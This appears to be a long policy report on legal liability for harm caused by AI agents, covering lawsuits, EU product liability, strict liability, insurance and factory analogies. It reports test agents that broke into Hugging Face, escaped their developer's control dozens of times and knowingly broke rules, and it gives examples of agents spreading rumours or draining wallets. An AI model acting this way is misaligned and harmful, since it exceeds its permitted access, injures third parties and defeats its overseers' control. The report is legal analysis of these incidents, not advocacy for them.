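| California's attorney general | November | OpenAI | Unfair competition and public nuisance laws | Penalties, court orders |

None of these suits appears to have produced a ruling on liability yet. Florida is the only claimant seeking damages, and it filed its suit before the break-in. On 28 September it also asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight.

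LASST's suit is the most direct test of section 1714.46. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST cites the section to stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents did the hacking. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

LASST must first show that it was itself injured. It says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the break-in instead of working on other projects. A court could reject this argument and dismiss the case without addressing AI.

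LASST must also prove that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's computers or caused the access. The Ninth Circuit's decision on Perplexity could help attribute the access to OpenAI. If software is only a tool and its user acts, then OpenAI acted, because it was running the agents itself and had no outside customer. But OpenAI's leaders say they did not know about the attack while it was happening. Federal hacking law has a similar intent requirement. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that hacking laws are poorly suited to holding companies liable for their agents.

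California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards. This is the strongest of the legal theories about the break-in because it rests on what people decided and said beforehand, which avoids the question of what the agents intended. A public nuisance claim, which concerns harm to the public at large, also lets the state sue without being a victim itself.

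Bonta says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 for each violation. If each loss of control counted as one violation, the penalty for 80 would be $200,000, very little for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count violations differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalty.

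The suit by the four nonprofits is much broader. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies partly on the developers' own warnings about catastrophic risks and argues that the five companies have no realistic plan to prevent further harm. Its breadth may be a weakness, since a judge could more easily order one company to fix a particular test environment than control how an entire industry develops its models.

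Other states are still investigating. In August, a coalition of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the break-in. They asked the company to protect employees who report harmful conduct and to stop the tests involved until it could show they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) followed with a subpoena on 24 August.

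Bonta's experience suggests that such demands can take a long time to produce evidence. In the complaint, Bonta says OpenAI answered California's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. This is one side's account, but if a state with subpoena power has had this much trouble, an ordinary victim would probably have more.

### Is ordinary law enough?

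President Trump's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, prefer existing liability law to new rules. Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be liable for what they build, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

There is a good case for this view. Courts have adapted negligence and product law to new technologies for more than a century. The Assembly committee notes that judges already handle cases about AI and discrimination or price-fixing by asking what people did with the software. Ordinary law can even deal with some cases where nobody knows who caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third, who could not show which one had hit him. The California Supreme Court held both liable unless one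 could prove that the other had done it.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, disagrees. According to Stanciuc, Weil fears that an agent could cause harm for which a person would be prosecuted, yet nobody might be liable under current law. Anthropic has also warned that liability for autonomous AI is legally unsettled, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026). In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed making developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. This would avoid the problem of intent for one kind of harm, but a claimant would still have to show that the limits were unreasonable.

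The two sides are partly talking about different cases. Bessent's argument works where one company built and ran the agents, as OpenAI did, or where a contract already says who pays. Weil's argument is strongest where a law requires intent, or where several companies each contributed a little to the harm. Frankfurt Kurnit expects cases involving chains of agents from different vendors to be especially complicated, but says these have not fully arrived.

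Both hunters in *Summers v. Tice* had been careless, so the rule from that case would not solve the hardest of these cases, in which no one may have been. Suppose the supplier had no duty to announce its new price list, the vendor had tested the reading step on hundreds of other lists, and the developer had warned that its model sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose too that the wholesaler had followed all the vendor's advice and set a limit, but one high enough to allow for its busiest nights. A court might well find that all four had taken reasonable care. The shop would then have no negligence claim against any of them, even if the court was willing to compensate financial losses.

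## How can an injured party be paid when the cause cannot be shown?

A shop that lost sales because of the wholesaler's surplus boxes would need evidence it has never seen. Most of it is in the vendor's trace, which a judge would need an expert to interpret. Even full disclosure might not be enough. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) points out that the user may not have fully chosen the path that led to the harm, and the developer may not have foreseen it.

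Lawmakers and scholars have proposed several ways to address this problem. Some would make it easier to prove a claim against the company that holds the evidence. Others would make a company pay even if it had been careful, or ensure that somebody has the money to pay.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products. It expressly counts software as a product, whether the software runs on the customer's own computer or the vendor supplies it over the internet. American courts have not settled whether software is a product.

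Suppose the wholesaler's reading step had also copied a wrong product code, and the workflow had bought an industrial drain cleaner instead of a household one. Suppose the wholesaler had then sent it to a shop, where a customer bought a bottle and burned her hands. Under the directive, she could claim against the vendor as the manufacturer of the ordering software. If the language model was a defective component, she could also claim against its developer. If either company was outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative in the EU would be liable too. The wholesaler would count as the software's manufacturer only if it had built the workflow for its own use or substantially modified the vendor's.

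Each liable company owes the injured party the full amount. If a court awarded €40,000 and the vendor was insolvent, the developer would have to pay all of it. A liability cap in the vendor's contract has no effect on the claim, and national law may not limit it either.

The customer has a receipt, a medical report and perhaps a delivery note with the wrong code. If these make her claim plausible, the court must order the vendor to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The vendor may have to compile new documents from its records, and the court can require it to make them easy to understand. The court can also protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may read a document.

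The injured party still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court must presume some of these in the situations below.

| What the customer shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The vendor did not disclose evidence it had to disclose | The software was defective |
| The software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The software was defective |
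| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | The software was defective |
| The software was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last row matters most for AI. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of the complexity that can make proof too difficult, and says the claimant need not explain how the AI system works. If the evidence makes a defect about 70% probable, a court that normally requires near certainty would reject the claim, but 70% might well count as "likely" under the directive. The customer also doesn't have to find the decisive error, because her claim concerns the whole product.

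The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that even the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, but this defence is unlikely to help when a model misreads a document, because engineers have long known that models do this. A vendor that controls its software's updates generally cannot argue, as the maker of an ordinary product can, that the defect arose after the sale. The preamble adds that a company remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm, so the vendor has little room to blame the model's autonomy.

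The model developer has a better defence, since it can argue that the defect was in the vendor's design. The vendor cannot reduce what it owes by arguing that the shop should have read the label, although the customer's own carelessness could reduce the amount.

Her hardest task may be proving any defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and the vendor would argue that nobody relies on ordering software for their safety. That argument would be weaker if the vendor had marketed its software to wholesalers of dangerous chemicals. She may find it simpler to claim against the shop for selling her the wrong product, which the directive still allows.

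### Losses outside the directive

The wholesaler cannot claim under the directive. Only natural persons can, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for work, data used for work, and purely financial losses. An order for too many boxes is also not a safety defect, because the preamble distinguishes products that are unsafe from products that are unfit for their purpose.

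The shop's lost sales fall outside the directive for the same reasons. The database that PocketOS lost to a coding agent would too, because it was business data. The directive therefore helps people physically injured by a workflow, but most of the harm from business workflows is likely to be financial.

The new rules give vendors a reason to keep good records, because a vendor without a trace will struggle to rebut a presumption. This incentive is limited because a court can order a vendor to disclose only evidence it has, so a vendor that never saved a trace has nothing to withhold. Under the preamble, courts should presume a defect if a product lacks legally required logging, which partly closes this gap. However, the EU AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems, which probably do not include the ordering workflow. The customer would then have to rely on the rule in the last row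 of the table, and a judge might accept the missing trace as one reason proof is so difficult.

### National laws and the withdrawn AI directive

The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules continue to cover earlier products. If an update substantially modifies a product, the directive treats it as a new product, so a workflow sold in 2025 could come under the new rules after a major upgrade.

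Member states have until the same date to write the directive into national law. In June, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed 13 countries with no significant progress, including France, Poland and Spain. On 17 August, the law firm Covington's blog Inside Privacy reported that Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted their laws and that eight other countries had published bills. If a country misses the deadline, a victim generally cannot rely on the directive itself to sue a private company.

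The national versions also differ. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from their drafts, so a claimant there would need to show only that proof is difficult. Most other countries have kept the defence for defects that nobody could have discovered, but Finland's draft omits it. However, Finnish courts could not make a defendant create new documents, whereas Danish courts could. Faegre Drinker expects such differences to encourage claimants to sue in the most favourable country.

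In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on carelessness. Under certain conditions, it would have let courts presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused what the AI did. Companies as well as individuals could have used it for any type of loss that national law compensates, so it might have helped the shop. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

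The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents revived the argument. In a European Parliament debate on 22 October 2026, the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked for a liability law that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had said much the same at a summit in Dublin the week before, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

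The AI Act requires companies to take certain precautions and lets regulators fine them, but it gives victims no right to compensation. Kokalari's reply therefore doesn't address Saliba's complaint. Van Sparrentak has also identified a gap, because the product liability directive covers products that companies sell or put into use in the EU, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of an internal test.

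### AI as an ultrahazardous activity

Under the directive, a victim can still recover damages only if the product was defective. American law has a broader form of strict liability for activities that remain dangerous however carefully people carry them out. A crew that blasts rock with dynamite must pay if debris damages a neighbour's house, even if the crew made no mistake.

*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that advanced AI should be subject to strict liability as an ultrahazardous activity. It relies on AI companies' own statements that their models are rapidly improving at breaking into computer systems and that safeguards are bound to be imperfect. Some of the danger therefore remains whatever precautions the companies take, which is the situation strict liability was made for. The company that hosts a model and the customer who uses it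 might each be liable for all of the harm. Judges would no longer need to study AI research to decide what reasonable care is, and companies would have a strong financial reason to find better safeguards.

Porcaro concedes that a claimant could lose, because courts have traditionally applied the rule on ultrahazardous activities to risks of injury and property damage, not to financial loss or stolen data. American courts also tend to exclude activities in common use, and many offices now use language models every day. A court could reasonably find that testing hundreds of hacking agents with their safeguards off is ultrahazardous but that using an agent to order boxes is not.

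Legislators could remove these obstacles for the worst cases. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. In a summary of the bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when only a few laboratories have access to the evidence. It also says that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller companies, which can do little to test or repair the models. The wholesaler's vendor may be in that position, but a loss of €132,000 is far too small for the bill to apply.

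After the Hugging Face break-in, Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, Stanciuc reports. The framework would presumably affect only a few companies and leave out ordinary business errors. Developers have not always agreed on such laws. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing Illinois bills on liability for AI catastrophes, Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*.

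Some people want criminal penalties as well as compensation. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* is sympathetic to Gabriel Weil's proposal to treat developers like keepers of wild animals, who pay for any harm the animals do, but argues that damages are not enough because they only move money between two parties. Several US senators from both parties also want civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

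### The Harvard dog framework

Jordi Weinstock, Jonathan Zittrain and Joshua Joseph at Harvard use the comparison with animals to sort AI systems. They ask how dangerous a system is and how "domesticated" it is, meaning how far it responds to a person or company that can answer for it. The table combines Weinstock's examples in the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026) with Farrar's account of liability in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (2026).

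| Class | Danger | Clear owner | Example | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | Air Canada's chatbot | The organisation that runs it |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | Military AI | The owner, under closer regulation |
| Fox | Low | No | An agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code | Often nobody, unless a creator was malicious or extremely careless |
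| Wolf | High | No | An agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet | Possibly nobody under existing law |

In Weinstock's view, access to money makes an agent much more dangerous. The wholesaler's workflow would therefore be closer to a pit bull if it had no spending limit and closer to a Pomeranian if it had one. It has a clear owner in either case.

The framework is less clear about the Hugging Face break-in, because "domesticated" covers both whether someone can control a system and whether someone is responsible for it. Farrar presents the break-in as a version of the wolf scenario, but OpenAI was running the agents, held their records and could switch them off. OpenAI lost control of its agents for a time but still owned them, and the owner of a dog that gets off its lead is usually still liable if it bites someone.

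Weinstock expects true wolves, agents whose actions nobody can connect to a person, to appear when agents delegate to one another through thousands of layers. Other agents may be more like stray dogs, left running after their original task has ended. One of Weinstock's remedies is to require the equivalent of a dog collar, which would identify an agent's owner. A bank's website could refuse any agent without one, and an online shop could let such agents browse but not buy.

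A victim could use a collar to identify whom to sue, but could still lose under ordinary negligence law for lack of proof, because the collar would not show what had gone wrong.

### Would strict liability work?

Strict liability could hold back open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. Their developers cannot monitor how people use them or withdraw the copies, and a developer that gives a model away has no income from it to cover claims. Kahn lists this among the drawbacks of strict liability. The EU's directive avoids part of the problem by exempting free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A vendor that builds such a model into a product it sells is liable for the model's defects.

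Kahn also warns that the rule might push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that had to pay for its customers' mistakes could control the risk better, and keep more of the profit, by running the services itself.

Strict liability can also weaken deployers' incentive to take precautions. A spending limit that costs the wholesaler €500 a year in delayed orders is well worth having if the wholesaler bears its own losses, but if the developer must pay for everything, the wholesaler saves €500 a year by leaving the limit off. A court could solve this by reducing the award to a careless wholesaler, but that doesn't work when the victim is someone else. Porcaro's version handles this problem better because it makes the user liable along with the host.

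The most serious problem is that a victim must still prove what caused the harm, even under strict liability, which only removes the need to prove that the developer was careless. If a workflow uses models from three companies, the victim must show whose model failed, and the best published attribution method names the wrong agent in more than a quarter of cases.

Courts have occasionally allowed claims without proof of which defendant caused the harm. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) includes market-share liability among the existing doctrines that might apply to AI. The California Supreme Court introduced it in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), where the claimant could not tell which company had made the drug that harmed her. Each manufacturer had to pay in proportion to its share of the market unless it could prove that it had not made that drug. If three developers had 50%,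 30% and 20% of a market, they would pay €50,000, €30,000 and €20,000 of a €100,000 loss.

Market-share liability suited a drug that many companies made to the same formula. AI models differ in how often they fail, so dividing a loss by market share would make careful developers pay for the failures of careless ones. The doctrine would be more useful as a last resort when a company had destroyed or never kept the records needed to identify the model that caused the loss.

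Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) makes the general case that liability gives companies a financial reason to find and test for risks before release. Liability's effect on record-keeping is less certain. A developer could no longer defend itself in court by proving it had been careful, but it would still want records showing that another company's model was to blame. The deployer would have a stronger reason to keep the trace, because it would need to connect its loss to the developer's model. If the law presumed a developer responsible whenever it had failed to keep its own records, both companies would have a reason to keep records.

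### Insurance for agents' mistakes

A victim who wins in court gets nothing if the liable company has no money. Insurance is the usual remedy, but when nobody can show the cause, payment depends heavily on the type of policy.

Liability insurance pays what the insured company legally owes to others, so the victim must still prove a claim against that company. The policy only ensures there is money to pay it. First-party insurance covers the policyholder's own loss and need not depend on anyone's fault. If the wholesaler had a policy against ordering errors, it would have to show that the error happened and what it cost, but perhaps not which step caused it.

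If the wholesaler's loss came to €66,000 after it had resold the boxes, an insurance policy with a €10,000 deductible would pay €56,000, compared with at most €30,000 from the vendor under an annual liability cap. The insurer could then pursue the vendor for the €30,000, and would have more experience of such claims than the wholesaler and more money to spend on experts.

Some insurers have started to exclude AI from their ordinary policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses for use from January 2026 that exclude claims arising from generative AI under general liability cover. For some kinds of professional and management liability, the American insurer W. R. Berkley has written a much broader exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI. Many older policies do not mention AI, so a company may not know whether it is covered until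 it makes a claim.

Insurers worry partly because AI failures can hit many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 5% chance a year of losing €132,000. It should expect about 50 losses a year, totalling €6.6 million. If the losses are independent, more than about 70 in one year would be very unusual, so the insurer could plan to pay up to about €9 million. But suppose all 1,000 businesses use the same language model, and the 5% is the chance that an update makes it misread all their price lists. The average cost is still €6.6 million a year, but the insurer would pay nothing in most years and €132 million in about one year in 20.

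Other companies sell cover designed for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025, Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for claims that arise when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded to insure AI agents, combines cover with a technical standard and an audit. A buyer should check what triggers payment. If an assessment had found that the wholesaler's reading step misread one list in 200, a single misreading might be within the expected rate, and the insurer might pay nothing.

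Insurance gives policyholders a direct reason to keep good records, since an insurer can refuse a claim that lacks them or charge more for a workflow that doesn't save tool responses. Insurers also see failures that companies never publish, so they could eventually work out how often workflows go wrong. Courts need to know this when they decide whether a missing safeguard was careless.

### Shared funds and no-fault schemes

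An AI company could cause more harm than its insurance and assets could cover. A proposal in Lawfare would make the leading AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them cannot pay. It is modeled on insurance guaranty associations, through which insurers in an American state cover claims against an insurer that has failed. If a company caused $50 billion of damage and could pay only $20 billion, the others would share the remaining $30 billion. Each company would therefore have a reason to check the others' safety measures and demand access to their incident records.

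A no-fault scheme would pay victims without a lawsuit. The *AI Liability Report* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, considers such schemes as an alternative to lawsuits over harm by AI agents. Under workers' compensation, for example, an employee injured at work is normally paid without having to prove that the employer was careless. The European Union's directive also lets member states use compensation schemes, preferably not publicly funded, for victims of defective products when no company can be held liable or the liable company is insolvent.

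A scheme for AI would still need some proof that an agent had caused the harm, or it would attract claims for ordinary business losses. A flat levy on deployers could also weaken their incentive to keep records, because a company with complete traces would pay as much as one with none. Lower levies for companies that keep traces would be a simple solution.

### Corporations run by agents

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) is about cases where nobody can tell which AI caused the harm or whom it was acting for. In its main example, set in 2030, a Claude agent offers to speed up a user's home internet connection. It makes seventeen copies of itself and consults models from several other companies. Three months later, the FBI tells the user that the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody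 admits to running the one that approved the change.

Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that people own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and its owners would have to disclose their identities. An agent would need a secure digital key to act for the company. It could give other agents more limited permissions, such as to make purchases of up to $100, and banks and suppliers would check these permissions before accepting an instruction.

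The wholesaler could put its ordering workflow into an A-corp that holds €10,000 and let the ordering agent spend up to €5,000 at a time. The supplier's system would reject the first order for €24,000 because it exceeded that limit. Under the proposal, the A-corp also could not borrow the argument from employment law that an agent had gone beyond its role, because the law would treat everything done with the A-corp's credentials as the A-corp's own act.

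Payment would be less certain with A-corps. Arbel and colleagues want owners to have limited liability, so that they normally lose only what they have put into the company. If the wholesaler had set no spending limit, the A-corp would owe €24,000 after the first night and have only €10,000 to pay it. Courts could make the owner pay the rest if the company was clearly underfunded for its business or the owner had used it for fraud, but the supplier would have to sue to find out.

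Arbel and colleagues defend limited liability by arguing that making owners pay for harm they could not have prevented deters nobody. They also expect limited liability to encourage people to use A-corps. These are good reasons if the aim is to prevent harm, but they do little for an injured person who needs compensation. A supplier can ask for a deposit before trading with a thinly funded company, but a stranger has no such chance before the company's agent injures them, so the law would need to require a minimum amount of capital or insurance.

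The proposal's most ambitious aim is to influence the agents themselves. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, and a court could take these from an A-corp that caused harm. Arbel and colleagues argue that the agents in charge would therefore take precautions and give important permissions only to agents that shared their goals. This threat would not have prevented the wholesaler's loss, because its ordering agent was already trying to buy the right quantity. It might have more effect on agents that knowingly break rules, as OpenAI's did, but nobody has tested it on a working A-corp.

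Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, has argued that businesses run by algorithms should be banned because they would mostly be useful for crime. Requiring disclosure of owners addresses part of this concern, but the people most likely to misuse an agent are also the least likely to register it. For this reason, Arbel and colleagues think the law may eventually have to make A-corps compulsory.

Both sides of a transaction would have reason to keep an A-corp's signed records. The supplier could use them to prove that the company had placed an order, and the owner to show which agent had permission to spend and how much. An injured party could follow the signatures to an owner without knowing which step had failed. But a signature shows only who authorised an action, not why the workflow got the quantity wrong.

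## Does the comparison with an unattended factory hold?

For decades, manufacturers have run machines unattended, and they have established ways to find faults, trace defective goods and decide who pays. Programmers borrowed the term "dark factory" from them. If the comparison is sound, a company like the wholesaler could use manufacturers' methods too.

### How empty is an unattended factory?

The usual example of an unattended factory is FANUC, a Japanese company that makes industrial robots. Kusuda (2008), in *Direct input and output system*, describes its system for manufacturing unattended for 720 continuous hours, or 30 days. Machine Design's *Barely There* gives 30 days only as one estimate of how long the factory can run while robots build about 50 robots a day.

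FANUC describes its factories in more modest terms. In *Introduction of Factories*, the company says its machining plants can run unmanned for long hours, including nights and weekends, but that workers and robots assemble some heavy parts together. At the Tsukuba machining plant, which opened in 2018, driverless carts link every stage from raw material to inspection. But FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* lists visual inspection and screw inspection as still difficult to automate.

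*Full Automation Using ROBOTS* gives the history of FANUC's sheet metal plant, which opened in 2000 as the company's first attempt at full automation and lost time to minor stoppages. FANUC changed the layout in 2011 and added inspections and better tracing of defects in 2016. When it renewed the original building in 2022, its goal was to run the equipment "for long hours with minimal staff" rather than with no staff at all.

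Xiaomi's smartphone factory in Beijing is a more recent example. The technology site New Atlas reported when the factory opened in 2024 that no humans worked on its production lines. The company's founder, Lei Jun, had claimed only that all the "key processes" were automated. Schmidt's *Factory visit at Xiaomi* describes a tour in February 2026, at the company's invitation, of a line that was 81% automated and had 220 employees. Some cleaned camera lenses under a microscope, and technicians responded when the system raised an alarm. *Inside Xiaomi's Beijing factory* (Zhakiyanova, 2026) calls the plant "almost fully automated".

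According to Xiaomi, a conventional line needs 450 people to make 300 phones an hour, while this one makes 600 with 220. That is about a quarter of the staff per phone, but the factory is still far from unattended.

*探访“黑灯工厂”* ("A visit to a dark factory"; 武 and 洪, 2026) describes an ore-processing plant in north-eastern China where robots patrol and clean the floor while staff control the whole process from a centre 2 kilometres away. The staff can watch and step in, whereas the wholesaler had nobody on shift anywhere.

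### General Motors and Tesla

General Motors opened its Hamtramck plant in Detroit in 1985 with the latest manufacturing technology. IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* recounts what the car industry analyst Maryann Keller saw there. Robots painted each other instead of the cars, and computers sent instructions that put body parts on the wrong vehicles. Production lines stopped for hours while technicians debugged the software.

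The monitoring equipment didn't help much because, according to the University of Texas' *Results*, computers produced more data than workers could read in time to adjust the robots. A year after opening, the plant was still running at half its capacity. It improved once managers removed unproven technology and gave employees a larger role, and defects per car fell by 73% between 1986 and 1991.

The California plant that GM owned jointly with Toyota is a useful comparison. According to the University of Texas' *Failure Reasons*, Toyota's managers organised workers there into teams and gave them more power to stop the line when they saw a problem, rather than filling the plant with new technology.

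Tesla made a similar mistake with its Model 3. Tesla (2018) told shareholders that it had added "too much automation too quickly", and it returned parts of battery production, some materials handling and two steps of final assembly to manual or partly manual work. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, acknowledged that the robots had contributed to months of "production hell", as Korosec (2018) reports in *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits ‘Humans Are Underrated’*.

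Tesla kept its robots for most of the process, including welding, where it said they had worked very well. It attributed much of this success to a simpler product. Every Model 3 used the same body frame, whereas the Model S had more than 80. Siemens, which sells factory software, also says that unattended production is easy for a standard product on a fixed schedule and gets harder as the product or schedule varies more.

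At both companies, problems such as a painted robot or a stopped line were hard to miss, and managers could put people back. The wholesaler's workflow, by contrast, ran smoothly on all six nights.

### How factories find faults

One of the oldest methods is to make a machine stop when something goes wrong. Sakichi Toyoda, whose family later founded Toyota, built a loom that shut down when a thread broke. Toyota's *Section 1. The Inventions and Ideas of Sakichi Toyoda* explains that nobody had to watch the loom constantly, so one operator could run several. Toyota calls this principle *jidoka* and still uses it in its car plants. When equipment stops, a display board called an andon lights up, and Toyota says people need to respond only when this happens.

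A broken thread has an immediate physical effect, which makes it easy to detect. Less obvious defects need special sensors. For example, the Chinese manufacturer TCL uses infrared sensors to detect refrigerant leaks at its air-conditioner plant, according to *Smart manufacturing brings about AI-native factories in China* (闫, 2026). A wrong pack size, however, has no physical effect until the boxes arrive.

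**Control charts.** Every process produces some defects, so a factory has to decide when there are too many to be chance. The American engineer Walter Shewhart introduced the control chart for this purpose in the 1920s. For the share of parts that are defective, the University of Minnesota Morris' *7.4.1 P Chart* gives this formula:

upper limit = p + 3√(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the normal defect rate and n is the number of parts in the sample. Suppose 2% of parts are normally defective and the factory inspects 400 each night:

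0.02 + 3√(0.02 × 0.98 / 400) = 0.041

The limit is 4.1%, or 16.4 parts, so the line stops at 17 defects. If the process hasn't changed, 17 or more defects will occur by chance on about one night in 300. If the defect rate doubles to 4%, the chart has about a 43% chance of detecting the change each night and will usually do so within three nights.

A factory can calculate the limit from recent results or base it on a fixed standard. With a fixed standard, the wholesaler's drift alarm would have gone off every night, because the earlier wrong orders could not have raised the limit.

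A control chart counts defects regardless of what each one costs. If the wholesaler ordered 400 products a night, one misread pack size would count as one defect, far below the limit of 17, even though it cost €22,000. The chart also depends on an inspection that recognises defects. The wholesaler's checker approved the wrong order, so the chart would have shown no defects.

Before production starts, engineers use failure-mode analysis to list the ways each part of a process could fail. Traditionally, they score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likely frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores. A team at the wholesaler might have scored a misread pack size at 7 for severity, 4 for frequency and 9 for difficulty of detection, giving a product of 252. Giving the checker the supplier's list might reduce the detection score to 3 and the product to 84.

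The scores are only opinions, and many manufacturers now use a table of priorities instead of multiplying the scores. The exercise is still valuable because it makes people ask how they would notice each failure. Its main weakness is that the team has to think of each failure first, and the failures of an agent that can send emails and write code are much harder to anticipate than those of a drill.

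A fault tree starts with an unwanted result and works back to the combinations of events that could produce it. For the wholesaler to send a wrong order, the ordering agent has to produce one and the checker has to approve it. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time and the checker independently misses 10% of wrong orders, the workflow will send a wrong order 0.1% of the time.

But an engineer who drew this tree for the wholesaler would find the recorded pack size under both branches, so the two errors would not be independent. The tree would have revealed the checker's design flaw before the first order, whereas an attribution method needs the trace of a failed run.

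A factory marks goods with a batch number that links them to the time, machine and materials that produced them. If a tool broke at 2 a.m., the factory can recall only what that machine made afterwards. In an AI workflow, a batch could be all the runs that used the same model version, instructions or stored record. A search for orders that used the pack size of 1 would have found all six of the wholesaler's wrong orders at once.

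### Who answers for a factory failure?

Responsibility in a factory usually falls on four parties, although one company can fill more than one of these roles. The table lists their main duties and the closest equivalents in the wholesaler's case.

| Party | Main responsibility | Closest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Machine builder | A safe design, with instructions for use | Model developer |
| Integrator, which combines machines into a line | The safety of the whole line | Vendor |
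| Operator | Maintenance, training and proper use | Wholesaler |
| Producer, which sells the goods | Defective goods that reach customers | Wholesaler, if its order harms someone |

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) sets the rules for the first two. It fully replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. A manufacturer must assess a machine's risks, design it to reduce them and document how it has done so. The regulation treats machines that work together under common control as a single machine, so the company that assembles the line must assess the whole line. A factory owner that builds a line for its own use has the same duty.

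Under the regulation, someone who makes a physical or software change to a machine that its maker did not plan for becomes the manufacturer of the affected part if the change creates a new danger requiring further protection. A machine must also be able to keep a log of new versions of its safety software for five years after each upload and, for certain self-learning systems, must keep data on safety decisions for one year.

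The regulation aims to prevent harm, mainly to people, and does not compensate victims. The operator is accountable to its workers under workplace safety law, and someone hurt by a defective product can claim compensation from the producer under EU Directive 2024/2853.

Machinery law doesn't cover an ordering workflow, which isn't a machine and has no moving parts that could injure someone. The most useful idea to borrow from it would be the integrator's duty to assess the combined system. If the wholesaler had connected a reading tool from one vendor to a checker from another, each vendor could truthfully say that its own product worked as described, and no machinery law would require anyone to assess the two together.

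### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker whose software sent customers' orders to the stock exchanges. On 1 August 2012, the software made unwanted trades for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets.

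Knight was preparing for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. In late July, a technician copied new code to seven of the eight servers that routed orders but missed the eighth, which still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched that function on.

The old function split a large order into smaller ones and stopped when it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight moved the code that kept count to another part of the system and did not retest the old function. When customers' orders reached the eighth server seven years later, the function kept sending out smaller orders without stopping. From 212 customer orders, it produced 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders had been filled, but did not send this information to the router.

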